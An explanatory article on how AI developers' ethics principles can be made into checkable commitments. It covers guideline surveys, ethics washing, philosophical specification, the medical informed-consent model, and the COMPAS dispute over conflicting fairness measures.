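# Turning AI developers' ethical principles into checkable commitments, and why agreement on them is hard

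## Ethical principles and commitments at AI companies

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements of the ethical principles they intend to follow. Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI had all done so by 2019, as had governments, professional associations and charities. The principles include fairness, privacy, safety and human control over machines. They are rarely specific enough to show a company what to do about a particular product, and outsiders usually cannot check whether the company has followed them. Researchers, governments and some of the companies have therefore tried to turn the principles into commitments that outsiders can check, and to get several companies to accept the same ones.

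Much of this effort concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse, whereas older systems did one job, such as sorting mail or reading X-rays. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier developers in 2026. The group changes because a model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary today. Laws use their own criteria to decide which developers to cover. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

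### Principle, commitment, standard and law

The same ethical concern can appear as a principle, a commitment, a technical standard or a law. The example here is whether people who chat with a machine know that it is a machine, which is one small part of transparency.

A principle is a general statement of what matters ethically that does not specify what to do in a given case. For example, the principle "AI systems should be transparent" gives a company reason to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, to publish its source code, and to explain to a customer why a system refused a loan. It leaves open which of these the company must do.

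A commitment is a public undertaking by a named developer to do something or refrain from it. It is voluntary if no law requires it and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. An operational commitment is specific enough to guide action and for people to determine whether it has been kept. Suppose a company announces that from 1 March every chatbot it offers to the public will open each conversation by stating that it is an AI system. Anyone could check this by opening a chatbot in April. Many real commitments are much looser, such as "We are committed to transparency", which no observation could show to be broken.

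A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets shared requirements, definitions or test methods so that different firms do the same thing in the same way. A standard for chatbot notices might specify the wording, how long the notice stays on screen, its form in a voice call and how to test whether users noticed it. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI standards, and *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for measuring how transparent a system is. Companies and governments also use "standard" more loosely. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, one of four guidelines compared in *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), is the company's internal rulebook. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described its 2019 recommendation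 on AI as an intergovernmental standard, although its core is five principles.

A law is a rule that a public authority makes binding and can enforce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds private companies without further national legislation (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). The recommendations of the OECD and of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, are not legally binding. They express a political intention and are addressed mainly to governments.

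A norm can be more binding without being more specific, so the four do not run in order from vague to precise. Article 50 is law, but it has an exception for obvious cases, and lawyers can argue about what is obvious. The invented company promise has no exception and leaves less to argue about, but the company can withdraw it next year.

### How the principles multiplied

Few statements of AI principles existed before 2016. Ben Green, in the opening article of the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements, of which two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Green links the increase to a series of scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 the press revealed that the firm Cambridge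 Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Many people in the industry attributed such harms to a lack of attention to ethics, and companies responded with principles, ethics teams and advisory boards. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had already founded the Partnership on AI in 2016.

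Governments soon endorsed principles too. On 22 May 2019 the OECD announced that its 36 members and six other countries had adopted its AI principles. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government backing, released fifteen of its own. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) compared the two texts with three European ones and found them remarkably similar. In November 2021 UNESCO issued a recommendation that 193 countries accepted.

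### The 2019 count and its successors

The best-known study of whether AI ethics guidelines agree is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which gathered 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88% of them issued after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations. The researchers coded the ethical terms in each document and grouped them into eleven themes. No theme occurred in every document, but five occurred in more than half.

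| Theme | Documents (of 84) | What the documents took it to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosing source code, or the use of data, or a system's limits, or who is responsible for it, or investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Avoiding bias, or respecting diversity, or a right to challenge decisions, or fair access to AI and its benefits |
| Non-maleficence (not doing harm) | 60 | Preventing discrimination, or loss of privacy, or bodily injury; less often, loss of trust or skills |
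| Responsibility | 60 | Holding developers to account, or designers, or "institutions", or "industry" |
| Privacy | 47 | Often undefined; protected by technical design, or by more research and awareness, or by regulation |

The right-hand column matters as much as the numbers. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents differed in how they interpreted a principle, the reasons they gave for its importance, the issues and actors they applied it to, and how they said it should be put into practice. On responsibility, the documents even disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable as a person is, or only humans could be. They also left unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict, and who should enforce any of them.

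The figure of 73 out of 84 therefore measures how widely a group of related words had spread, and is weak evidence that the issuers wanted the same thing. The transparency theme included "explainability", "communication", "disclosure" and even "showing", so a document that asked for published source code and one that asked for friendlier explanations both counted towards it.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), one of the larger surveys done since 2019, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 groups of principles. The most common were much the same as in 2019, with reliability and safety added. Nearly two thirds of the documents dated from 2017 to 2019, which suggests that the boom in principles was short. 98% of the documents contained guidelines without legal force, and only 2% offered practical tools for following their recommendations. Even among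 government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. The documents also still defined the same principles differently. One tied fairness to AI providing economic opportunities for everyone, and another to AI systems not causing unjust harm. A company could satisfy the second definition by withdrawing a faulty product, without doing anything towards the first.

In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) selected 436 charters and manifestos from 730 candidates. All 436 were in English, and none was legally binding. Using software that groups words that tend to occur together, they found clusters of technical, regulatory and business language. The clusters did not change when they repeated the analysis on only the 257 documents that used the vocabulary of transparency. Engineers, regulators and marketing departments were all using this vocabulary, so readers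 could no longer tell from it what kind of document they had or what its writers wanted. The method counts words and cannot show what a given author meant by them, but its results here support what the earlier researchers had found by reading.

*Governing AI in the World of Work*, a review of 245 guidelines, found that most raise concerns about labour, but only a small minority mention the International Labour Organization or its labour standards, which offer detailed norms they could have cited. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) examined the grammar of AI ethics guidelines and traced part of the difficulty of applying them to wording that obscures or omits the person who must act. "Bias should be minimised", for example, states a duty without assigning it to anyone. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described such guidelines as agreeing on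 principles but not on how to put any of them into practice.

### Ethics washing

Critics suspected early on that the vagueness was convenient. They use the term "ethics washing" for a company's adopting the language of ethics to look responsible or hold off regulation without changing what it does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Morley and colleagues quote, separates "bluewashing", where a company makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to seem more ethical than it is, from "ethics shopping", where it picks whichever available principles justify what it already does. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) describes a third practice, ethics lobbying, in which companies point to their own codes of conduct to delay or weaken legislation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term "ethics washing" to cases where ethics becomes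 a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint, while product plans and release schedules shape the real decisions.

Part of the charge concerns motives, which are hard to establish from published documents. The claim that principles have little effect is easier to test, and some evidence supports it. Khan and colleagues report an experiment in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no difference to software developers' decisions. That code addresses individual professionals, however, and the result may not hold for principles adopted by a company's management. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that the hundreds of existing frameworks have changed how anyone designs AI systems, and cites surveys in which developers report pressure to put performance ahead of ethics.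 Even a sincerely adopted principle may give engineers no instructions, so these findings do not prove bad faith.

Defenders of principles reply that a public statement gives critics something to hold a company to. Morley and colleagues call the emerging consensus a benchmark that outsiders can use to state their expectations and evaluate what developers deliver. They also call it fragile, since nothing stops a company from switching to a different set of principles when that suits it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) acknowledges the complaint that principles are "toothless" but points out that they drive criticism and were already shaping regulation in the EU and the United States. European events fit this account fairly well. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act came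 into force in 2024. This sequence does not show that the guidelines led to the law, or that no company tried to slow it down, but voluntary principles did not prevent legislation there. In the same journal issue as Green's article, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti looks for a middle course between ethics washing and what she calls "ethics-bashing", which is dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it.

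The strength of the reply depends on how the principle is worded. Green quotes a typical line from the company statements, "AI should be socially beneficial". If a critic accuses a company of falling short of that, the company can answer that its products do more good than harm, and the dispute can continue indefinitely because there is no agreed test for falling short. A screenshot would be enough to show that a company had broken the chatbot promise.

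### Two questions

To make a principle checkable, someone has to decide who must do what, by when and for whom, and what evidence would show that they had done it. Each decision narrows the principle, and people who all endorsed the general statement may object to the narrower version.

A common explanation for why the parties do not agree on one set of such commitments is that they hold different values. Carroll and colleagues provide some support for this. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features, and preferences varied by country and by the use of the system. But companies, governments and campaigners might also disagree because they believe different things about the risks, because a given commitment would burden some of them more than others, or because they use the same word for different things.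 The 2019 count includes a difference that has more than one possible explanation. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. This could be because technical solutions, unlike audits, do not let outsiders into the company, or because engineers tend to think of engineering solutions.

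## Deriving a specific duty from a general principle

Moral philosophers use the term "specification" for narrowing a principle until it states a definite duty. Henry Richardson introduced the term in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Writers on medical ethics soon took it up because doctors, like AI companies now, accepted a few broad principles that gave them little help with particular cases.

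### Specification, deduction and balancing

Richardson's definition concerns the relation between two norms, a norm being any statement of what someone ought to do. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions that a narrower norm must meet to count as a specification of a broader one:

- Everything that satisfies the narrower norm also satisfies the broader one, when people read both as having no exceptions. If N is the set of actions that comply with the narrower norm and G the set that comply with the broader one, then N ⊆ G. Richardson calls this extensional narrowing.
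- The narrower norm adds substance, such as what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Attaching an exception, or turning "always" into "sometimes", is not enough.
- The additions are relevant to the broader norm.

One specification of the norm "AI developers should be open about the risks of their models" is "AI developers should publish accurate results of their safety tests before they release a model". The specification states who must do what and when, and a developer that follows it is being open about risk. If it also required developers to plant a tree for every model, that part would fail the test of relevance, because planting trees doesn't make a developer more open about risk.

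Extensional narrowing is harder to achieve than it looks. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the textbook that made principlism standard in medical ethics. Principlism relies on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. To specify respect for autonomy, they offered the rule that doctors should follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. An advance directive states what treatment a person wants if they become unable to decide. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) gives a counterexample: a patient changes her mind before losing the ability to decide, but never amends the directive. A doctor who follows it obeys the rule but fails to respect her autonomy. Under Furlan's version of the rule, doctors should "respect the autonomy" of patients by following their directives. That wording arguably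 avoids the problem, but anyone checking on the doctor must then judge what respect for autonomy required, which is the question the rule was supposed to settle. Commitments by AI companies face the same trade-off. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has produced a document, but the company can produce it without fulfilling its purpose.

Deduction applies a rule to a case that plainly falls under it. If all chatbots must identify themselves as machines, and this product is a chatbot, then it must identify itself as a machine. This works when the rule is already specific. But from "AI systems should be transparent" and "this is an AI system", it follows only that this system should be transparent, which doesn't tell its engineers what to do. Some philosophers who entered medical ethics in the early 1970s hoped to do better by starting from a complete moral theory, such as utilitarianism.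 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, the attempt was short-lived, mainly because there was no agreement on which theory to apply. Even people who shared a theory found that it was usually compatible with several policies.

Balancing is a way to handle conflicts between principles. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, any of which another duty can override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* discusses his example of someone who must choose between keeping a promise to meet a person and preventing a serious accident, and who ought to prevent the accident. Ross saw no general rule for comparing the strength of duties, so people have to judge each case. That judgement leaves both duties unchanged, whereas specification changes the norms themselves, and the new norm then applies to every similar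 case.

Suppose parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion their child needs. A doctor who uses balancing would weigh the parents' authority against the harm to this child. Beauchamp instead rewrote the norm about parental authority so that doctors must respect a refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect, or violates the child's rights. If refusing the blood is neglect, the conflict disappears. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that such rules only hide the conflict. Whoever wrote the exceptions had already decided that the child's welfare outweighs the parents' authority, and the rule does not explain why.

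Richardson objects that balancing depends on intuition and so gives people little basis for reasoning together. Beauchamp replies in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that a judgement is not arbitrary as long as it stays within the demands of the principles. In practice, both men use specification and balancing. Richardson's long example about whether to use disposable nappies despite their environmental harm includes some balancing, and in later editions of their textbook, Beauchamp and Childress specify first and then balance whatever conflict remains.

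Whoever is right about this, specification has an advantage for public commitments because outsiders can compare a norm written in advance with what the company later did. A company that balances principles case by case can find a justification for almost any decision afterwards. The objection about hidden reasons still applies, but a company could address it by publishing its reasoning alongside the rule.

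Furlan defends a more radical position, the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of rules can capture what morality requires because an unforeseen fact in a new case may change which considerations matter. If that is correct, nobody can specify "be transparent" completely. This is less of a problem for a single commitment than for a whole moral code, since a commitment has to cover only one class of cases. But the thesis is still a reason to expect that some commitments will have bad results when companies keep them to the letter.

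### The medical model: informed consent

Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021), in *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, offer informed consent in medicine as a model for AI companies. It starts from a value, respect for persons. Medicine interprets this as respect for autonomy, meaning people's right to make their own choices about treatment and research. Doctors therefore may not manipulate or deceive patients, or be overly paternalistic towards them. The main way of putting autonomy into practice is to require informed consent, which has three conditions:

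- **Disclosure:** the patient receives clear, accurate and relevant information about the situation and the decision.
- **Comprehension:** the information comes in a form that the patient can understand.
- **Voluntariness:** the patient decides without coercion or undue influence.

These conditions are still too general for a hospital to follow. Ethics committees, professional organisations and the boards that review medical research work out what researchers must tell a volunteer, how much a patient has to understand, and how a doctor can give an opinion without pressuring the patient. They arrive at concrete practices, such as giving information in the patient's primary language and not obscuring the risks. An inspector could check the language requirement by looking at the consent form. The practices differ between emergency departments and ordinary clinics, and the medical profession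 is still revising them decades after it adopted the principle.

None of these steps follows from the previous one by logic alone. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) recounts that the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to maximise benefits to patients and minimise harms. A doctor of that time could sincerely have claimed to respect patients while making their decisions for them. Even now, medicine does not apply the autonomy interpretation consistently. According to the encyclopedia's entry on bioethics, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer points out that research ethics remains paternalistic in some ways. For example, review boards protect volunteers from studies the boards consider too risky, although the volunteers might be willing to accept the risks.

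### From transparency to a dated duty

Microsoft states its transparency principle as follows: "AI systems should be understandable." Basl and colleagues say that to derive a duty from a principle like this, an organisation has to settle why transparency matters in the setting, to whom it is owed, and what form it should take. They distinguish four forms. A system is interpretable if experts can work out how it turns inputs into outputs, and explainable if the people affected can get an explanation that justifies a decision. The third form, justified opacity, is when the organisation gives its reasons for using a system that nobody fully understands. The fourth is allowing audits of a sample of decisions.

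The right form depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation to see whether the lender acted fairly and what to change before reapplying. Interpretability also helps establish that the lender obeyed the law. For a tool that diagnoses minor conditions, where mistakes do little harm, Basl and colleagues think it is enough to justify using an opaque system by its accuracy and to keep auditing its results. The purpose of software that searches for new drugs may be scientific knowledge, which calls for interpretability.

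Suppose a frontier developer, Company A, turns Microsoft's sentence into this commitment: "From 1 March 2027, on the day we make a new general-purpose model available to the public, we will publish on our website the results of every safety test we ran on it, including tests it failed. We will leave out only details that would help someone cause serious harm." To write this, the company had to make at least six choices that the principle did not settle.

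| Question | Company A's choice | Other choices compatible with the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Why be transparent? | So that outsiders can judge whether the model is safe | So that people can challenge decisions about them; so that scientists can learn from the model |
| To whom? | The public | Regulators; customers; people affected by a decision |
| In what form? | A report of test results | An explanation of individual answers; access for auditors |
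| How much? | Every safety test, including failures | A summary; the tests that the company considers important |
| When? | On the day of public release | A month earlier; once a year; when staff begin using the model |
| With what exceptions? | Details that would help someone cause serious harm | None; trade secrets as well |

Some of these choices are partly practical, because a report takes time to write and the company may not know which details are dangerous. Others are plainly ethical or political. Publishing a month before release would let critics object while the company could still change its mind, but publishing on the day would only inform them. The exception requires weighing openness against security, so this specification involves balancing too. The wording also leaves open whether an updated version counts as a new model, and whether a test carried out by a contractor counts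 as one that "we ran".

A lender could start from the same five-word principle and commit to sending every rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision within ten days. Company A could fully keep its own commitment without ever explaining a decision to anyone.

Company A's undertaking has the same weakness as the advance directive rule. The company could comply with the wording by posting nine hundred pages of raw scores that no outsider can interpret. It could add a duty to write a summary "in plain language", but then people could argue about what counts as plain.

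Basl and colleagues draw a similar lesson from justice. A bank and a public welfare agency may both start from the principle that people have equal worth. They think justice requires the bank to provide at least equal treatment and equal access, which it might pursue by explaining refusals and submitting to regular audits. The agency has a mission to help particular groups, so it may also need to presume applicants are eligible, seek out people who have not applied, and help them claim. It would therefore be a mistake to impose one detailed standard of justice on every organisation that uses AI.

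### Three other approaches

The first step in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (Canca, 2020) is to sort principles into core and instrumental ones. Core principles concern things that are valuable in themselves, and Canca recognises three: respect for autonomy, beneficence (which here includes avoiding harm) and justice. Instrumental principles, such as transparency, privacy and accountability, matter because they serve the core ones. When Canca's organisation, AI Ethics Lab, sorted published AI principles under the three core headings, each heading accounted for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the total.

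Canca's main practical claim is that instrumental principles are interchangeable. Judges and defendants need to understand software that helps set bail, so explainability is crucial there. It is unnecessary in software that manages a car's energy use, where drivers need information about safety and developers can prevent harm through rigorous testing. A checklist called the Box helps developers find the core principles at stake and choose the instrumental ones that serve them best. When core principles conflict, Canca advises calling in an ethics expert. For instance, a team building a system to diagnose a dangerous contagious disease may urgently need personal data. Using the data without consent would violate autonomy, but the delay from asking for consent would cause deaths.

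This method would have made Company A think about its purpose before a report. It suits a team designing a product better than a public that wants assurance, because a company free to swap one instrumental principle for another could replace publication with private testing. The testing might protect users just as well, but outsiders could not tell. People who value privacy for its own sake will also reject the method's treatment of it as merely instrumental.

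Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is concerned with the process of drafting, and with principles meant for governments rather than companies. The model is the European Commission's expert group, whose ethics guidelines came out in 2019. Stix proposes three pathways to what she calls actionable principles:

- **A preliminary landscape assessment.** Before drafting, the group studies the technology, existing law and public understanding. A group starting from the principle that AI should not unduly influence people might find that a Californian law already requires some online bots to identify themselves, but does not cover everything AI produces.
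- **Participation and feedback from many sectors.** The group includes people whom the technology may harm, and consults outsiders before, during and after drafting. The European group took comments on a draft. After publication, the Commission tested its assessment list through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum.
- **Mechanisms to support implementation.** The principles come with tools, such as testing procedures, audit trails and ways for employees to report concerns.

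As evidence that this can work, Stix notes that the Commission built its early plans for AI legislation on the group's seven key requirements. That is only one case, and the Commission may have been unusually willing to listen because it had set up the group itself. Critics, including members of the group, also complained that industry had too much influence. Stix's pathways can improve what drafters know and whom they hear from, but drafters still have to choose between publication on release day and a month earlier.

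Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns the company's principles into requirements for its own teams. *Responsible AI in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that the version rebuilt that year separates models, platform services and applications, and takes account of whether Microsoft is developing or deploying them. Core requirements always apply. Further requirements apply to particular scenarios, and Microsoft can change these as capabilities and risks change. For example, systems with the most significant cyber capabilities face some of the strictest risk management.

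This structure resembles the medical model, in which emergency departments and clinics follow different practices under one principle. It also operates on a large scale. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of uses it classes as sensitive. These numbers measure effort. To judge the effect, an outsider would need to know how many products the reviews changed or stopped, and whether those were the right ones. The standard's flexibility is also a drawback, since Microsoft can revise a requirement that has become inconvenient as easily as one that has become obsolete.

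### Mittelstadt's argument

If each of these methods leaves choices to the people applying it, widespread agreement on the principles may be worth less than it seems. Mittelstadt argues for this conclusion, and the argument has five premises, the last of them implicit:

1. AI principles rely on concepts such as fairness and dignity, which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways.
2. To guide developers, someone has to turn the principles into intermediate norms, and these into detailed requirements.
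3. Nobody can deduce the norms from the principles alone, because the norms also depend on the technology, its use and local circumstances.
4. At each stage, therefore, someone makes a new decision about what ought to be done, and there is no universally accepted ranking of principles to settle it.
5. People who agree on a principle have not thereby agreed to the later decisions.

Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the norms and requirements that people derive from it, and each stage of the derivation needs its own justification. For example, every issuer that endorsed transparency in the 2019 count could reject Company A's commitment without contradicting itself.

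The conclusion is a sound warning against treating a popular principle as a mandate for a particular rule. Mittelstadt's further claim that the consensus has "little bearing" on whether specific requirements are justified seems too strong. A company that endorses transparency can reject Company A's undertaking, but if it rejects every way of being transparent, it has gone back on its endorsement. It can therefore fairly be expected to propose an alternative. This reply assumes that the parties mean roughly the same thing by "transparency". If the first premise holds in full, they may not have agreed even on the general principle.

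Another reply is that specific norms do not have to be justified by general ones. The philosopher John Rawls held that when a particular judgement conflicts with a principle, people can revise either one. Many people are more confident that a company should not conceal a failed safety test than they are of any general account of transparency. If so, the rule against concealment can be justified without such an account. Mittelstadt's demand for separate justification at each stage is compatible with this, and he recommends developing standards from case studies as well as from principles.

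### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics has the same logical gap between principles and practices, yet hospitals obtain informed consent. Mittelstadt attributes this to four things that medicine has and AI development lacked in 2019.

Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders, and the interests of developers, users and the people affected by a system may diverge. This contrast still holds in 2026, even under the EU's AI Act, which restricts what companies may do but does not make them trustees for their users.

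Medicine also has a long professional history, with detailed norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines, and Mittelstadt found the codes of the main computing associations short and theoretical by comparison. Companies have since developed some shared practices. Microsoft, for instance, takes part in joint work on safety benchmarks and is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations. But these practices do not make AI development a profession with common training and a shared idea of what makes a good practitioner.

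The third advantage is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing and review by peers. AI companies have many more methods now than in 2019. For example, Microsoft's tool ASSERT turns written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests. But it is still hard to call these methods proven, because Carroll and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that ethics frameworks had changed the design of AI systems.

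Legal and professional accountability has changed most. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. In 2019 a software engineer who broke a professional code risked at most expulsion from an association, and in most countries could still work. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms unlikely in the near term. Five years later the AI Act came into force, with binding duties that take effect in stages. He had written that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users. By that test the approach has partly succeeded, because the EU now has a framework that draws partly on the expert group's principles but lacks the fiduciary duties. The Act also applies to companies and does not require individual developers to hold anything like a medical licence.

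Medicine is a less settled model than the comparison suggests. Annoni (2026) argues that the long dispute over principlism is between incommensurable views, with one side deriving norms from systematic moral theory and the other starting from practice. Doctors did not have to wait for philosophers to resolve it. The medical institutions that Mittelstadt admires also developed partly in response to failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings, and in the United States the Belmont Report of the late 1970s followed the exposure of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt accepts that AI development could acquire similar institutions, but he expects this to be harder because large teams build the systems, no one person fully understands them, and developers may never see the people they harm.

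Research on codes of ethics suggests that a profession may not be essential. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. A company can do that without its engineers belonging to a profession, and a regulator can press it to do so. Public commitments bind companies in any case, and there are far fewer frontier developers than engineers. Mittelstadt recommends moving from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations.

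AI developers' lack of a common aim is harder to make up for. A doctor and a review board who disagree about a consent form are both supposed to be acting for the patient. But when Company A decides whether to publish its test results on release day or a month earlier, the better choice may differ for its shareholders, its competitors and the public.

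## When two readings of one principle cannot both be met

A developer can both publish its safety tests and explain individual decisions to customers, because the two duties don't conflict. But people can derive two reasonable, measurable duties from fairness that no realistic system can meet at the same time. The best-known example is the dispute over ProPublica's 2016 report on software in American criminal courts.

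### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS software scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. American officials use such tools when deciding on bail, parole and, in some states, sentences. ProPublica obtained the scores that over 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, had received after arrests in 2013 or 2014, and looked at whether police arrested them again within two years. It counted a score above 4 as high risk.

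The argument turned on three measures:

- **Precision**, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of people with a high-risk rating who go on to reoffend.
- **The true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of reoffenders who had a high-risk rating.
- **The false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but had a high-risk rating anyway.

ProPublica based its accusation on error rates. The false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and white defendants who reoffended were about twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe on this point. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues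 (2016) report that 63% of Black defendants rated high-risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white ones.

Both sides agreed that a risk score should be free of racial bias, and each could cite an accurate statistic to support its position. Hamilton, in the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, lists the choice of error measure among the strategies used in the debate.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a data processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive rates, so the mistake doesn't explain the dispute.

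### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern was no accident. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Then, in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To see why, take a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags TPR × pN of those who reoffend. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

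Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| Others with a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
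| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as such a person in group B. The vendor can remove this gap only by opening another:

- It could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%. The tool would then wrongly flag 160 people there, and precision in group B would fall to 50%.
- It could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80% in both groups. The tool could then flag only 125 people in group A, and would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders there while still catching 160 of the 200 in group B.

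The formula also shows when the conflict disappears. If the base rates are equal, all the terms on the right can be equal too. If a yes-or-no tool produces no false positives, as with perfect prediction, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a tool can miss some reoffenders, provided that it misses the same share in each group. Outside these cases, equal precision rules out equal error rates.

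Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and the same goes for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups.
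- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Under calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. This is true however the scores are produced, so the result applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

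### What a promise to test for bias leaves open

A company might promise to "test for unfair bias" before releasing a product like this. Its testers would report that groups A and B fare equally if they compared precision, but a fourfold disparity if they compared false positive rates. Either way, the company would have kept its promise and could release the product. The promise commits the company to almost nothing until it names a measure, the groups it will compare and the largest gap it will tolerate.

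Naming the measure is part of specifying the principle, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one measure. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict.

The two readings matter to different people. A judge needs a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. If it meant an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and 50% in the other, the judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same rating differently by group. A defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the chance of being rated high-risk by mistake. Chouldechova calculates the effect of these mistakes under a simple policy that gives one sentence to high-risk defendants and a shorter one to the rest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups is the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in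 false positive rates. With sentences of 24 and 12 months and the rates in the table, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve 1.8 months more on average.

Context often narrows the choice of measure under a general commitment, but it doesn't always settle it. When a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, false positives cause the harm. The federal PCRA score is meant to direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high rating may bring help, and a false negative means that someone misses out on it. But COMPAS had a definite context and the two sides still disagreed, because that context includes both the judge and the defendant, whose concerns differ. Context helps frontier developers even less, because their customers may use one model both to screen job applicants and to sort patients. A developer that relies on context would have to commit to a measure for each important use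 or require its customers to choose one.

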